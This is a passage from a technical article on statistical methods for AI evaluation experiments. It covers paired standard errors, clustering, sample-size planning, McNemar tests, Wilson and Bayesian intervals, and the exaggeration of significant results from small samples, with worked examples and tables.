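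The comparison with the unrelated concept has a more basic flaw. There were 563 problem-concept pairs, or about eight concepts per problem, and +0.219 is the average of the highest estimate on each problem. The control had only one estimate per problem. If none of the prompts had any effect and the model solved a problem 30% of the time, ten runs would give 3 successes on average, but the best of eight sets of ten would give about 5.1. The "top concept" would then appear to have an effect of about +0.21 through luck alone.

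Chance could therefore account for nearly all of the reported advantage. The p-value, below one in a million, doesn't rule this out, because the test compares the best of several estimates with a single one. Noise alone would make between a third and a half of the estimates positive, so it isn't surprising that 42% were. Ten failures in a row are also fairly common, with a probability of 11% if the success rate is 20%. The −0.500 is harder to explain by chance, because a model that really solved the problem half the time would fail ten times in a row only about once in 1,000 sets of ten runs, though the baseline rate may itself be inaccurate.

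Okita could fix the comparison by choosing the top concept from one set of runs and estimating its effect from a new set, or by trying eight unrelated concepts per problem and taking the best of those too. Okita suggests also trying other phrasings, since every result uses the same one, and telling the model to assume mastery of all the candidate concepts at once, to see whether a general hint works just as well. Neither of these two checks has been done yet. For now, the experiment doesn't show that the right concept helps more than an unrelated one, and it gives even less support to the claim that the prompt sets mastery.

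The full CIKA system raised accuracy on 2,821 competition problems from 35.8% to 69.7%, but the prompt is only part of what changed. The system also splits problems into parts, searches through many approaches and stops when it finds a correct answer. It can use more than 110 calls to the model on one problem, compared with 8 for the baseline. Okita calculates that 110 independent attempts, each with a 5% chance of success, would succeed at least once 99.6% of the time. Okita has not yet compared CIKA and the baseline with equal numbers of calls.

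### Changing the model's internals

A researcher with access to a model's internals can switch off a component, replace its output or change the model's weights (the numbers learned in training). Almost any large change makes a model worse, so researchers usually compare the result with that of a random change of the same size, as well as with the intact model.

*Artificial Aphasias in Lesioned Language Models* (2026) switched off one type of weight in the early layers of Gemma-3-1B, a small Google model, and, as a control, a matched set of random weights. Responses were about nine times as long after the random change as after the targeted one, so the amount of damage alone doesn't explain why the targeted change made responses so much shorter. *DV-Lens* (2026) matched its control more closely, by changing the same number of columns in the same weight matrices and scaling the random changes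 to the same size. The targeted edits succeeded 30.8% of the time on average, and the random ones 3.1%.

Random controls like these show that the location or direction of a change matters, but not that the change affected only one concept. *Causal Effect Estimation with Latent Textual Treatments* (Feldman, Venugopal and colleagues, 2026) addresses this problem in experiments where a model writes texts for people to react to. It uses a sparse autoencoder, a second network that translates the model's internal values into a long list of features, many of which a person can name. The researcher increases one feature, translates the list back into internal values and lets the model continue writing. A social scientist could use this to find out which qualities of a speech make it seem civil.

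Feldman and colleagues warn that this kind of steering is rarely "surgical", because increasing one feature can change others. Increasing a feature too much also makes the text incoherent, so they had another model score every text for coherence. Some features barely responded, or didn't change until the setting reached a certain level and then jumped. They therefore defined the treatment by how strongly the feature appeared in the finished text, and compared the top fifth with the bottom fifth. This gives up part of the advantage of an experiment, because the measured strength also depends on the topic and on chance. To reduce the problem, they kept only starting texts that had produced at least one text in each group.

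They then had to adjust for everything else that differed between the texts. An *embedding* is a list of numbers that summarises a whole text. A good embedding also records the treatment, so texts with the same embedding are either all treated or all untreated, and adjusting for it violates positivity. Feldman and colleagues therefore subtract from each number the part that the treatment predicts, and adjust for what is left. In simulations with a true effect of 5, this greatly reduced the error.

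However, the simulations favour the method because the researchers generated the outcomes from the same reduced embeddings. The subtraction can also remove too much. If steering makes every text longer, the subtraction removes this difference in length from the adjustment, so the effect of length remains in the estimate. Feldman and colleagues prove that the bias is at most 2Lδ, where δ measures the unwanted differences that remain between treated and untreated texts after adjustment, and L measures how sensitive the outcome is to them. The method is therefore accurate only if the steering was already fairly precise or the adjustment captures most of its side effects.

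### Changing the training data

Nadkarni, Elazar and colleagues (2025), in *Rewriting History*, repeated parts of the training of OLMo 2, an open model with public training data and saved copies from different stages. They loaded a saved copy, edited the next batch of documents and trained the copy on the edited batch. The control started from the same copy and was trained on the original batch.

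Using the published model as the control would save a training run but exaggerate the effect. Training twice on identical data gives slightly different models, which Nadkarni and colleagues attribute to the way the work is divided among chips. They also tested only questions that the original run had just learned to answer, so its score on them was 100%. On OpenBookQA, a set of science questions, the 7-billion-parameter model scored 78.0% after retraining on unchanged data and 65.3% when the researchers replaced the 1,000 documents that best matched each question. The estimated effect is −12.7 points, but a comparison with the original run would have given −34.7.

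They also tested whether a model learns a fact, such as the capital of France, from documents that mention both "Paris" and "France". Replacing these documents reduced accuracy on the target facts, but accuracy stayed 31 to 67 points above the score for always guessing the most common answer. Replacing every document that mentioned either name stopped the learning completely, but this edit was far less specific because it replaced 17% to 44% of the batch instead of 0.5% to 4.7%. Accuracy on other facts, the negative control, barely changed in either case, which suggests that the edits didn't make the model worse in general. Even the narrower edit was imprecise, because many documents that mention both names don't state the fact.

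The same examples can also have different effects depending on how a researcher changes them. In *From Reweighting to Rewriting*, Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied fine-tuning, a later stage of training in which a model learns from sample questions and responses. They used a mathematical estimate of each example's influence to select 2.5% of the data, changed those examples, and measured how often four open models then declined to answer questions with no known answer. Deleting the selected examples or doubling their weight had weak and inconsistent effects, sometimes in the wrong direction. When they instead rewrote the responses to decline the questions, the models consistently declined more often. They kept the order of the training data fixed and, as a control, made the same changes to random examples. Rewriting the selected examples generally had a larger effect than rewriting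 random ones, but deleting or reweighting them had no reliable advantage over doing the same to random ones.

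## How is the average effect calculated, and how large is its error?

The team with the 50 maths problems gets an average effect of +0.12 whether it subtracts one success rate from the other (the unpaired method) or averages the 50 per-problem differences (the paired method). But the two methods give different standard errors, and only the paired method's is correct for this experiment.

Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, sets out both formulas for language models. The unpaired formula adds up the error in the two averages. A yes-or-no outcome with success rate p has a variance (average squared distance from the mean) of p(1 − p), so

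SE(unpaired) = √(0.52 × 0.48/50 + 0.40 × 0.60/50) = 0.099

The paired formula uses only the differences. With d(i) for the difference on problem i, d̄ for the average difference and n for the number of problems,

SE(paired) = √(Σ(d(i) − d̄)² / (n(n − 1))) = √(11.28 / (50 × 49)) = 0.068

A 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors on either side of the estimate. It runs from −0.07 to +0.31 with the unpaired formula and from −0.01 to +0.25 with the paired one. Both intervals rely on a normal approximation that can fail in samples this small. The unpaired formula would be right if the team had used 50 problems for control and a different 50 for treatment.

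### Why pairing helps

The variance of a difference depends on how the two outcomes move together:

Var(treated − control) = Var(treated) + Var(control) − 2 Cov(treated, control)

The covariance is positive when the model tends to succeed on the same problems in both conditions. For yes-or-no outcomes, the covariance is the share of problems solved in both conditions minus the product of the two success rates. Here it is 17/50 − 0.52 × 0.40 = 0.132. The variance of a single difference is therefore 0.2496 + 0.24 − 0.264 = 0.2256, instead of the 0.4896 given by the unpaired formula. With separate sets of problems, the team would need about 109 problems in each condition to match the precision it gets from 50 shared ones.

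The covariance comes from the difficulty of the problems. If the 50 problems happen to be easy, both success rates go up and their difference changes little. Luck in individual runs doesn't contribute, because the treated and control runs draw their random numbers separately. Sharing the random numbers, as Corvelo Benz and colleagues did, can add a second covariance because good luck in one run then tends to coincide with good luck in the other.

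The covariance of 0.132 corresponds to a correlation of 0.54. Anthropic's *A statistical approach to model evaluations* (2024), a summary of Miller's paper, reports correlations of 0.3 to 0.7 between the question scores of different frontier models, so 0.54 is realistic. Pairing requires only keeping the results for each problem.

### Variation between problems and between runs

Another sample of 50 problems would give a different estimate, and so would another set of runs on the same 50. Miller separates these two sources of error. If the team makes K runs per problem in each condition and averages them, the squared standard error is

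SE² = (ω² + σ²(T)/K + σ²(C)/K) / n

Here ω² is the variance of the instruction's true effect across problems. The terms σ²(T) and σ²(C) are the variances between runs on the same problem, averaged over problems, under treatment and control. Adding runs per problem reduces only the σ² terms' contribution to the error, while adding problems reduces the contribution of all three terms.

How much the team would gain from extra runs depends on something its table can't show. The model may be consistent, so that each problem always ends the same way in a given condition. All the variance then comes from the problems, and ω² is 0.2256. Or the model may be variable, as in the earlier example where it always solves 14 problems, never solves 12, and solves the other 24 in 25% of control runs and 50% of treated runs. In that case ω² is only 0.0156, while σ²(T) is 0.12 and σ²(C) is 0.09. These also add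 up to 0.2256, so a study with one run per condition has the same standard error either way. (It is 0.067 here instead of 0.068 because these variances are exact and need no n − 1 correction.)

| Runs per problem in each condition | Standard error if the model is consistent | Standard error if the model is variable |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.067 | 0.067 |
| 2 | 0.067 | 0.049 |
| 5 | 0.067 | 0.034 |
| 10 | 0.067 | 0.027 |
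| Unlimited | 0.067 | 0.018 |

Repeating runs on the same 50 problems does not reduce the error for the consistent model. For the variable model, it cuts the error by more than half, but even unlimited runs would leave an error of 0.018, because a different set of 50 problems might contain more or fewer that the instruction helps with.

### Why the team can't pool its runs

With ten runs per problem in each condition, the team should average each problem's ten runs in each condition, subtract the control average from the treated average, and calculate the standard error from the 50 resulting differences. Pairing the 500 treated outcomes with the 500 control outcomes and treating the 500 differences as independent would give a standard error of √(0.2256/500) = 0.021. That is too small for the variable model, whose true standard error is 0.027. It is far too small for the consistent model,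 whose standard error should stay at 0.067 because its ten runs on a problem in a given condition all produce the same answer.

Treating repeated measurements on the same prompts as independent can make intervals much too narrow. Zhou, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?*, ran 16 models five times on each of 99 programming problems. For a typical model, an interval that pooled all 495 runs was only half as wide as it should have been for predicting performance on new problems. With correct intervals, 12 of the 15 adjacent pairs in their ranking were too close to separate. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) reports a more extreme case, with measurements from many generations and paraphrases of a few prompts. It calculates that treating every row as independent would inflate the effective sample size more than a hundredfold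 in one of its analyses.

Zhou and colleagues also found that pooled intervals were about twice as *wide* as necessary for someone who cares only about those 99 problems. For that reader, error comes only from the variation between runs, not from the choice of problems.

### Related problems

Problems can also resemble each other. If the team's 50 problems were really 10 templates with five sets of numbers each, an instruction that helps with one version of a template would probably help with the other four, and the 50 differences would give less information than 50 independent problems would.

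Clustered standard errors allow for this. The analyst puts related problems into a cluster, adds up the deviations d(i) − d̄ within each cluster, squares each total, and then sums over clusters:

SE(clustered) = (1/n) × √(Σ over clusters of (Σ within cluster of (d(i) − d̄))²)

Deviations in the same direction reinforce each other before the squaring, which makes the standard error larger. Miller applied the single-score version of this formula to Anthropic models on three sets of questions:

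| Questions | Clusters | Ordinary standard error | Clustered standard error | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DROP (reading comprehension) | 588 passages | 0.44 | 1.34 | 3.05 |
| MGSM (school maths in several languages) | 250 questions, each translated | 0.86 | 1.62 | 1.88 |
| RACE-H (reading comprehension) | 1,045 passages | 0.46 | 0.51 | 1.10 |

When each cluster contains m problems, the standard error grows by a factor of about √(1 + (m − 1)ρ), where ρ is the correlation between results in the same cluster. If the differences within the team's templates had a correlation of 0.3, the factor would be √2.2 = 1.48 and the standard error would rise from 0.068 to 0.101.

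The standard error of a treatment effect depends on the correlation between differences within a cluster, which can be much lower than the correlation between scores. A difficult passage lowers the score in both conditions, so its effect largely cancels out of the difference. Miller's ratios describe single scores, so they may overstate the correction that a paired experiment needs. In the variable-model example, ω² makes up only 7% of the variance of a single-run difference, so ρ can't exceed 0.07 and clusters of five would raise the standard error by at most 13%. The correction would matter more if the team averaged many runs, because averaging reduces the variation between runs and any variation shared within clusters would then make up more of the total.

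Adjusting the error for clustering requires a reasonable number of clusters. *GYROval* (2026), a benchmark of cultural values, cites a rule of thumb of about 50. In *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, Qiu (2026) tested the effect of having fewer by repeatedly drawing 100 maths problems and scoring a small model on them. The score's standard deviation was 2.7 percentage points when every problem came from a different template, and 9.2 points when ten templates supplied ten problems each. The ordinary 95% interval was about equally wide in both cases, so with ten templates it contained the right value only 51% of the time. Resampling whole templates, a common way to allow for clusters, raised this to 85%.

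The method's intervals never contained the right value on 40 programming tasks from a single code repository, where there was only one cluster to resample. Qiu did much better by estimating ρ from other data, such as earlier models' results on the same benchmark, and widening the ordinary interval accordingly. On the maths problems, this brought coverage back to between 93% and 98%.

### How many problems a study needs

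Miller turns the variance formula around to plan a study. To detect a true effect of size δ with 80% probability, using the usual 5% significance level, a paired study needs

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (ω² + σ²(T)/K(T) + σ²(C)/K(C)) / δ²

independent problems, with K(T) runs per problem under treatment and K(C) in control. The 1.96 sets the false-positive rate at 5%, and the 0.84 sets the probability of detecting the effect at 80%. Halving the effect means four times as many problems.

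In Miller's first example, detecting a difference of 3 percentage points between two models takes about 730 questions, not the 969 that Miller reports. The models' expected scores are spread evenly between 0 and 1, with a correlation of 0.5. The scores have no run-to-run variation because the researcher reads the probability of the right answer directly from each model. Each model's scores have a variance of 1/12 and their covariance is 1/24, so ω² is 1/12 + 1/12 − 2 × 1/24 = 1/12. Miller mistakenly sets ω² to 1/9, which gives 969, and concludes that new evaluations should have at least 1,000 questions. *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (2026) reproduces the 969 from the same ω².

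The other example has only 198 questions, and the models write out answers that vary between runs, with σ² = 1/6 for each model. Miller again uses ω² = 1/9, and calculates that increasing the runs per question from one to ten lowers the minimum detectable effect from 13.2 to 7.5 percentage points. With ω² = 1/12, it falls from 12.9 to 6.8, and even an unlimited number of runs would lower it only to 5.7.

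By the formula, the team needs 123 problems to detect a true effect of 12 points with one run per condition. The formula requires values for ω² and σ², which can't be estimated separately from single runs. Zhou and colleagues found that two or three runs on half of their problems were enough for a rough estimate of each.

### Lowering the temperature doesn't help

Miller advises against setting the temperature to 0 to remove the variation between runs. In Miller's example, a model answers true-or-false questions, and its chance of being right is spread evenly from 0 to 1 across the questions. The variance between questions is 1/12 and the variance between runs is 1/6, for a total of 1/4.

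At temperature 0 the model always gives its more probable answer. It is then always right on half of the questions and always wrong on the rest. This removes the variation between runs but triples the variance between questions, to 1/4. The error is unchanged in a study with one run per question, but it is larger in a study with many runs, because averaging over runs doesn't reduce the variance between questions.

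Setting the temperature to 0 can also shift the average score. If the model's chance of being right runs from 1/3 to 1 instead, its average score is 67% at the normal temperature and 75% at temperature 0. Likewise, a treatment effect measured at temperature 0 may not match the effect on the model people use, because the model behaves differently at that temperature.

Ning, Li and Kong (2026), in *Agentic RAG Evaluation*, tested whether lowering the temperature makes a comparison more precise, using models that search the web and then answer from the documents they find. They compared two search strategies on 96 questions, keeping the documents fixed and varying only the temperature of the final answer. Repeated answers disagreed 3.4% of the time at temperature 0 and 14.3% at the higher temperature. The standard error of the comparison was almost the same, at 2.38 and 2.36 points respectively,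 so making the answers more consistent did not make the comparison more precise.

For questions with a one-word answer, Miller recommends using the model's probability of the right word as the score. This removes the variation between runs without changing the model's behaviour. This method doesn't work for the team's maths problems, where the model writes a whole solution, so the team has to average scores over runs.

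In *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, Messing (2026) points out that averaging over more problems, prompt wordings and runs reduces random error within one design, but not the part of a result that depends on the chosen temperature, model or scoring method. A researcher can only find out how much those choices matter by repeating the study with different choices.

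### Measured noise in real evaluations

In *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, Wang (2025) measured how large the two sources of error are in practice. Wang collected millions of results on individual questions and made a paired comparison of every two models on each evaluation, more than 100,000 pairs in total. Where the data included several answers per question, Wang split the variance of each difference into *prediction noise*, which comes from running the model again, and *data noise*, which comes from the choice of questions.

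The split needs a correction when there are few runs, because every average still contains some random variation between runs. In the variable-model example with five runs per condition, the averaged differences have a variance of 0.0576, nearly four times the true ω² of 0.0156. The analyst has to estimate the variance that this variation adds and subtract it. Without the correction, Wang's estimates of data noise from five answers per question were off by about 70% on MATH-500, even with 2,000 resampled questions.

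Wang found that prediction noise is usually larger than data noise in a paired comparison. On MATH-500, the standard error from the choice of questions was typically less than half of the one from rerunning the models. Averaging over runs can therefore make a paired comparison much more precise. Wang illustrates this with HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, for typical pairs of models that solve about half of them:

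| Method | Standard error of the difference | Difference needed for p < 0.05 |
|---|---|---|
| Unpaired, one run | 6 points | 11 points |
| Unpaired, averaged over runs | 4 points | 8 points |
| Paired, one run | 4 points | 8 points |
| Paired, averaged over runs | 1–2 points | 2–4 points |

Pairing removes most of the effect of difficulty and averaging removes most of the effect of chance, so both are needed to reduce the two sources of error.

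The gap was larger still for two versions of a model that Wang followed through training from the same starting point. On SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 software tasks, the standard error from the choice of tasks was about one sixth of the standard error from prediction noise. Averaging 36 runs would cut the prediction error to a sixth, making it about equal to the error from the choice of tasks. The total error would then be √2/6, or about 0.24, of the original prediction error, so the experiment could detect effects about a quarter as large. Adding a sentence to a prompt is also a small change to a single model, so the team's experiment may well behave the same way.

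These results seem to conflict with those of Zhou and colleagues, who found that unlimited repetition would narrow a model's confidence interval by only 14% typically and 23% at most. On average, their models got the same result in all five runs on about 80% of the problems. Zhou and colleagues also used a fairly low temperature of 0.3, but the results differ mainly because they studied one model's score, while Wang studied the difference between two scores. Variation in difficulty between problems causes most of the error in a single score but mostly cancels when one score is subtracted from another, while the random variation from the two sets of runs adds up. In the variable-model example, the choice of problems accounts for 63% of the variance of the control score but only 7% of the variance of the treatment effect.

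Wang also found that the total noise is easy to predict. For two models of similar accuracy p, the variance of the difference in a single run is usually close to p(1 − p). For the team, this rule gives a standard error of √(0.40 × 0.60/50) = 0.069. The team could have calculated this before starting if it knew the control success rate. On CRUXEval, a test of reasoning about code, the total also stayed about the same when the temperature changed. Most of the noise was prediction noise at a temperature of 0.8 and data noise at 0.2, which fits Miller's argument that lowering the temperature mostly turns prediction noise into data noise.

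The rule fits less well when models are close to guessing on multiple-choice questions. All of Wang's data come from tasks with right and wrong answers, and the analysis doesn't account for clusters. Wang also warns that a precisely estimated effect can be trivial. For example, given enough runs, a model with a 61% chance of answering each true-or-false question correctly is detectably better than one with a 60% chance, but both would get nearly everything right by taking a majority vote over many answers.

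### Dividing the budget between problems and runs

Running each problem many times, as Wang's results might suggest, is a good idea if a team has a fixed set of problems and a computer checks the answers, as with programming tasks that come with tests. Extra runs then take only computing time, while new problems may be hard to find.

If a person must read every solution, each extra run uses a label that could have gone to a new problem. Suppose the team can label 500 solutions. It could run the 50 problems five times in each condition, or find 200 more and run all 250 once in each condition. For the variable model, the standard error is 0.034 with five runs on 50 problems and 0.030 with one run on 250. For the consistent model, the figures are 0.067 and 0.030. Adding problems gives a smaller error for both models because it averages out both the randomness between runs and the differences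 in effect between problems, while repeating runs averages out only the randomness.

New problems aren't always free, however. Zhou and colleagues give a formula for the best number of runs on a single score. Adapted to a paired comparison with equal numbers of runs, it is

K = √( (σ²(T) + σ²(C))/ω² × c(problem)/(2 × c(run)) )

where c(problem) is the cost of finding and checking a new problem and c(run) is the cost of one run, including its label. Suppose a new problem takes 30 minutes of someone's time and labelling a solution takes 10. For the variable model, the best number is then four or five runs per condition. If automatic checking brought the cost of a run down to the equivalent of 6 seconds, it would be about 45. With a large bank of ready-made problems c(problem) is close to zero, and one run per condition is best.

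Ning and colleagues tested different ways to spend a budget of about 34 million tokens, where both questions and runs used up tokens:

| Questions | Searches per question | Answers per search | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 446 | 2 | 1 | 1.03 points |
| 298 | 3 | 1 | 1.18 points |
| 174 | 2 | 5 | 1.54 points |

Adding questions gave the most precise comparison for the same number of tokens. It also gave a more precise comparison than adding searches per question for the same amount of money, when searches cost between $0 and $1 per 1,000. But Ning and colleagues couldn't tell whether spending the money on more questions or more answers would give a more precise comparison at any search price, even zero.

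The same trade-off arises when several people label the same output. *Finding Replicable Human Evaluations via Stable Ranking Probability* (2024) found that rankings were more stable when each item was rated once than when half as many items were each rated twice.

A team can also repeat runs on only some of its problems. *Cost-Efficient LLM Evaluation* (2026) uses the disagreement between repeated runs to decide how narrow an interval for a model's score can safely be. On LiveCodeBench, a set of programming tasks, its intervals were typically about 31% narrower than those from uniform random sampling with the same 1,100 outputs. The team with the maths problems could run 20 of its 50 problems a second time in each condition. This would take 40 more labels and give a first idea of whether its model is closer to the consistent or the variable case.

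## What can a sample of fifty problems show?

Using the paired formula, the team calculated a 95% confidence interval from −0.01 to +0.25. This interval relies on a normal approximation that is rough with only 50 problems, so the team should check its result with a test that doesn't use that approximation.

### McNemar's test

McNemar's test uses only the discordant pairs, the problems where the treated and control runs had different outcomes. The team has 12 of them, 9 gains and 3 losses. The other 38 problems ended the same way in both conditions, so they don't favor either prompt.

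If the instruction has no effect on average, a discordant pair is as likely to be a gain as a loss, and the 12 pairs behave like 12 tosses of a fair coin. The probability of 9 or more gains is then

(220 + 66 + 12 + 1)/4,096 = 0.073

The numbers in the bracket count the ways to get 9, 10, 11 and 12 gains, and 4,096 is 2^12. Nine or more losses would have been just as surprising, so the two-sided p-value is twice this probability, or 0.146. An instruction that does nothing would produce a split at least this uneven about one time in seven. Researchers usually call a result significant if p is below 0.05.

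A split of 10 to 2 would have given p = 0.039, so the conclusion depends on a single problem. Two wrong labels on one of the three losses would change it.

The calculation doesn't use the total number of problems. Nine gains and three losses among 5,000 problems would also give p = 0.146, although the estimated effect would be 0.0012 instead of 0.12.

The test can't reach significance at all if there are too few discordant pairs. When all m of them go the same way, the two-sided p-value is 2 × (1/2)^m:

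| Discordant pairs, all gains | p-value |
|---|---|
| 5 | 0.063 |
| 6 | 0.031 |
| 7 | 0.016 |
| 8 | 0.008 |

With fewer than six discordant pairs, p cannot fall below 0.05, and with fewer than eight, it cannot fall below 0.01. Detecting the effect of a treatment that rarely changes the outcome therefore requires many problems, even if every change is an improvement.

This exact version of the test is stricter than it needs to be. With 12 discordant pairs, the p-value can be 0.039 or 0.146 but nothing in between, so a team that rejects below 0.05 has a false-positive rate of only 3.9%. *The McNemar test for binary matched-pairs data* (2013) compared five versions of the test in 9,595 scenarios with 10 to 100 pairs. The exact version's false-positive rate was barely above 3% even with 100 pairs, so it often missed real effects.

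The article recommends the *mid-p* version, which counts only half the probability of the observed split. For the team's result, this gives 0.073 − 0.027 = 0.046, or 0.092 after doubling. The mid-p test's false-positive rate never exceeded 5% in any of the scenarios. The simplest version, which uses a normal approximation, gives p = 0.083. Its false-positive rate exceeded 5% fairly often, but never by more than 0.4 percentage points. The team's result is not significant under any of the versions.

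Software doesn't always follow this advice. *evalci* (Chandrahas, 2026) describes an evaluation library that uses the exact test below 25 discordant pairs and a normal approximation with a "continuity correction" above that. The 2013 article advises against both tests because they miss too many real effects.

### Intervals that work with few problems

Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, tested how well the usual intervals, which rely on the central limit theorem (CLT), perform on small benchmarks. The theorem says that averages of many independent results approximately follow a bell curve. Bowyer and colleagues drew 100 true success rates at random between 0 and 1. For each rate, they simulated 200 datasets at each of four sizes, with 3, 10, 30 and 100 questions. They then checked whether the interval from each of the 80,000 datasets contained the true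 rate.

With 100 questions, the normal 95% intervals contained the true rate only 92.5% of the time, and less often with fewer questions. Bootstrap intervals, which resample the observed results many times to see how much the average varies, were also too narrow.

The trouble is easiest to see when the success rate is near 0 or 1. The normal interval for a success rate p̂ on N questions is p̂ ± 1.96 × √(p̂(1 − p̂)/N). If a model fails every question, p̂ is 0 and the interval shrinks to a single point, as if the result were certain. With one to three successes in 50, the interval extends below zero. Bowyer and colleagues found both problems on a tool-use benchmark with 20 questions.

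The Wilson interval avoids both. It contains every rate p for which the observed rate would be within 1.96 standard errors, using the standard error that p itself implies. Solving for p gives, with z = 1.96,

(p̂ + z²/2N ± (z/2N) × √(4N p̂(1 − p̂) + z²)) / (1 + z²/N)

The control runs had 20 successes in 50, which gives a Wilson interval of 0.28 to 0.54 and a normal interval of 0.26 to 0.54. The two intervals differ much more when the success rate is near 0 or 1. In the simulations, the Wilson interval had close to the right coverage even with very few questions.

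The Wilson interval applies to one success rate, but the team needs an interval for a paired difference. Bowyer and colleagues use a Bayesian model, which starts from a prior, a probability distribution over the unknown quantities set before seeing the data, and updates it with the results. The unknowns here are the success rate under treatment, the success rate in control, and a correlation ρ. The Bayesian model assumes that each problem produces two hidden scores, one per condition, drawn from bell curves with correlation ρ, and that a run succeeds if its score is above zero. The prior makes all values from 0 to 1 equally likely for each success rate, and it gives more probability to positive values of ρ because hard problems tend to be hard in both conditions.

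The calculation takes four steps:

1. Draw 10,000 combinations of the three unknowns from the prior.
2. For each combination, work out the probabilities of the four cells of the table: right in both conditions, a gain, a loss, and wrong in both.
3. Weight the combination by how probable it makes the observed table. For the team, the weight is p(both right)^17 × p(gain)^9 × p(loss)^3 × p(both wrong)^21.
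4. Resample the combinations in proportion to their weights, and take the middle 95% of the differences between the two success rates.

For the team's data, the interval runs from about −0.02 to +0.26. Under the model, the probability that the instruction helps on average is about 95%. A p-value can't be read that way, because it is calculated assuming that the instruction has no effect.

Arawjo (2026), in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, compared this method with simpler ones in further simulations. An interval devised by the statisticians Bonett and Price did better in the worst cases and had better control of false positives. It adds one imaginary gain and one imaginary loss to the data and then applies the ordinary paired formula, so the team would use 10 gains and 4 losses in 52 problems:

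| Method | 95% interval for the team's effect |
|---|---|
| Normal, paired | −0.01 to +0.25 |
| Bonett–Price | −0.02 to +0.25 |
| Bayesian, paired | −0.02 to +0.26 |

The choice of method hardly matters here because neither success rate is near 0 or 1 and the difference between them is modest. In Bowyer and colleagues' paired simulations, the normal intervals did badly with few questions, but they drew the two success rates independently, so the rates were often far apart. When they set the two rates equal, which is closer to the case of a small prompt edit, the normal and Bayesian intervals had very similar coverage.

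Arawjo also found that no bootstrap interval reached 95% coverage on paired yes-or-no data, even with 100 problems. *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation* (Kotawala, 2026) recommends the bootstrap for graded scores. In its simulations, the bootstrap's false-positive rate was within one percentage point of 5%, but those simulations used 500 questions. The bootstrap seems fine with 500 problems but a poor choice with 50.

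### The prior matters when data are few

The Bayesian interval depends on the prior, which is an obvious objection to it. Bowyer and colleagues chose flat priors so that the data would determine the interval, but a flat prior on each success rate is not neutral about the difference between them. It implies a 50% chance that the effect is bigger than 29 percentage points in one direction or the other, which few people would expect from a five-word instruction.

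Suppose a sceptical analyst thinks that most such instructions change the success rate by less than 10 points, and represents this belief with a bell curve centred on zero with a standard deviation of 0.05. Combining this prior with the team's estimate of 0.12 and standard error of 0.068 gives a best guess of +0.04 and an interval from −0.04 to +0.12. If 500 problems had produced the same proportions of gains and losses, the analyst's best guess would be +0.10, much closer to the team's 0.12.

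Bowyer and colleagues reply that analysts rarely know enough to choose an informative prior well, and that a bad one can bias the result. When they generated data from success rates that did not match their flat prior, the Bayesian intervals were sometimes too wide, but their coverage generally stayed at least as good as that of the normal intervals. These are good reasons to use a flat prior when reporting the data. For predicting the instruction's effect on the next thousand problems, the sceptic's approach seems more sensible than using +0.12, to the extent that the sceptic's prior reflects experience with similar instructions.

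### When nothing happens in 50 runs

Researchers often use small samples to look for rare failures. Suppose the team also checks whether the model ever invents a theorem, and finds no case in the 50 treated runs. If the true rate is p, the chance of seeing none is (1 − p)^50. This falls to 5% when p is 0.058, so the team can say with 95% confidence that the rate is below about 6%. The rule of three approximates this upper bound as 3/N, where N is the number of runs.

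The two-sided Wilson interval has a slightly higher upper limit because it leaves only 2.5% in each tail. With no events, the limit is z²/(N + z²), or 7.1% for 50 runs. *When Empathy Misses the Goal* (2026), a benchmark of models' advice, uses this method to report an upper limit of 5.6% for a failure that never occurred in 65 responses.

To show that a failure occurs in fewer than 1% of runs, the team would need about 300 runs with no failures. If neither condition produces a failure, there are no discordant pairs, so the comparison is uninformative. Even if the instruction raised the failure rate from 0 to 3%, the team would have a 22% chance of seeing no failures on the fifty problems.

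### How often 50 problems would detect the effect

Suppose the instruction raises the true success rate by 12 points, with gains on 18% of problems and losses on 6%, as in the team's sample. The normal approximation gives a 43% chance that a new study of 50 problems would find a significant effect. Counting all possible splits gives 40% for the mid-p test and only 31% for the exact test. So a study of this size would miss the effect more often than not. The team would need about 123 problems for an 80% chance of detecting it, according to the sample-size formula in the previous section, and somewhat more with the exact test.

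Turning the same formula around gives the minimum detectable effect, the smallest true effect that a study would detect 80% of the time:

minimum detectable effect = 2.80 × √(variance of one difference / n)

The variance of one difference is the discordant share minus the square of the effect, which for the team is 0.24 − 0.12² = 0.2256. Holding it there:

| Problems | Discordant pairs expected | Minimum detectable effect |
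|---|---|---|
| 20 | 5 | 30 points |
| 50 | 12 | 19 points |
| 100 | 24 | 13 points |
| 500 | 120 | 6 points |

The 30-point figure for 20 problems is impossible, because an instruction that changes the outcome on 24% of problems can raise the success rate by at most 24 points. Even if every change were a gain, a study of 20 problems would have the required six discordant pairs only about a third of the time.

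The minimum detectable effect depends on both the number of problems and how often the two conditions disagree. In *Where Do Reported Long-Video QA Gains Come From?* (2026), adding written evidence to the prompts of models that answer questions about long videos led to disagreement on only 2.5% to 7.5% of questions. Changing which video frames the models saw led to more disagreement. A gain of 3.0 points from the written evidence was therefore more informative than a gain of 3.5 points from the frames on the same number of questions. With 5% disagreement instead of 24%, 500 problems would be enough to detect an effect of about 3 points.

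These figures hold only if the problems are unrelated. Qiu estimates that 40 software tasks from two code repositories give only about as much information about one model's score as 26 tasks chosen at random.

Using power to reinterpret an existing result is also a mistake. The 43% above is the probability that a future study would reach significance if the true effect were exactly 0.12. If the team argued that its own result missed significance only because the power was 43%, it would be restating its p-value, since power calculated at the observed effect follows directly from that p-value.

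### Significant results from small samples exaggerate

Low power also distorts the results that reach significance. Suppose the true effect is 0.05 and the conditions again disagree on 24% of problems. The standard error with 50 problems is 0.069, so an estimate must be at least 1.96 × 0.069 = 0.135 from zero to be significant. Every significant gain is therefore at least 2.7 times the true effect. Statisticians often call this exaggeration the winner's curse.

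| True effect | Problems | Chance of a significant result | Average size of significant estimates |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 50 | 11% | 0.17 |
| 0.05 | 500 | 63% | 0.06 |
| 0.12 | 50 | 43% | 0.18 |
| 0.12 | 500 | over 99% | 0.12 |

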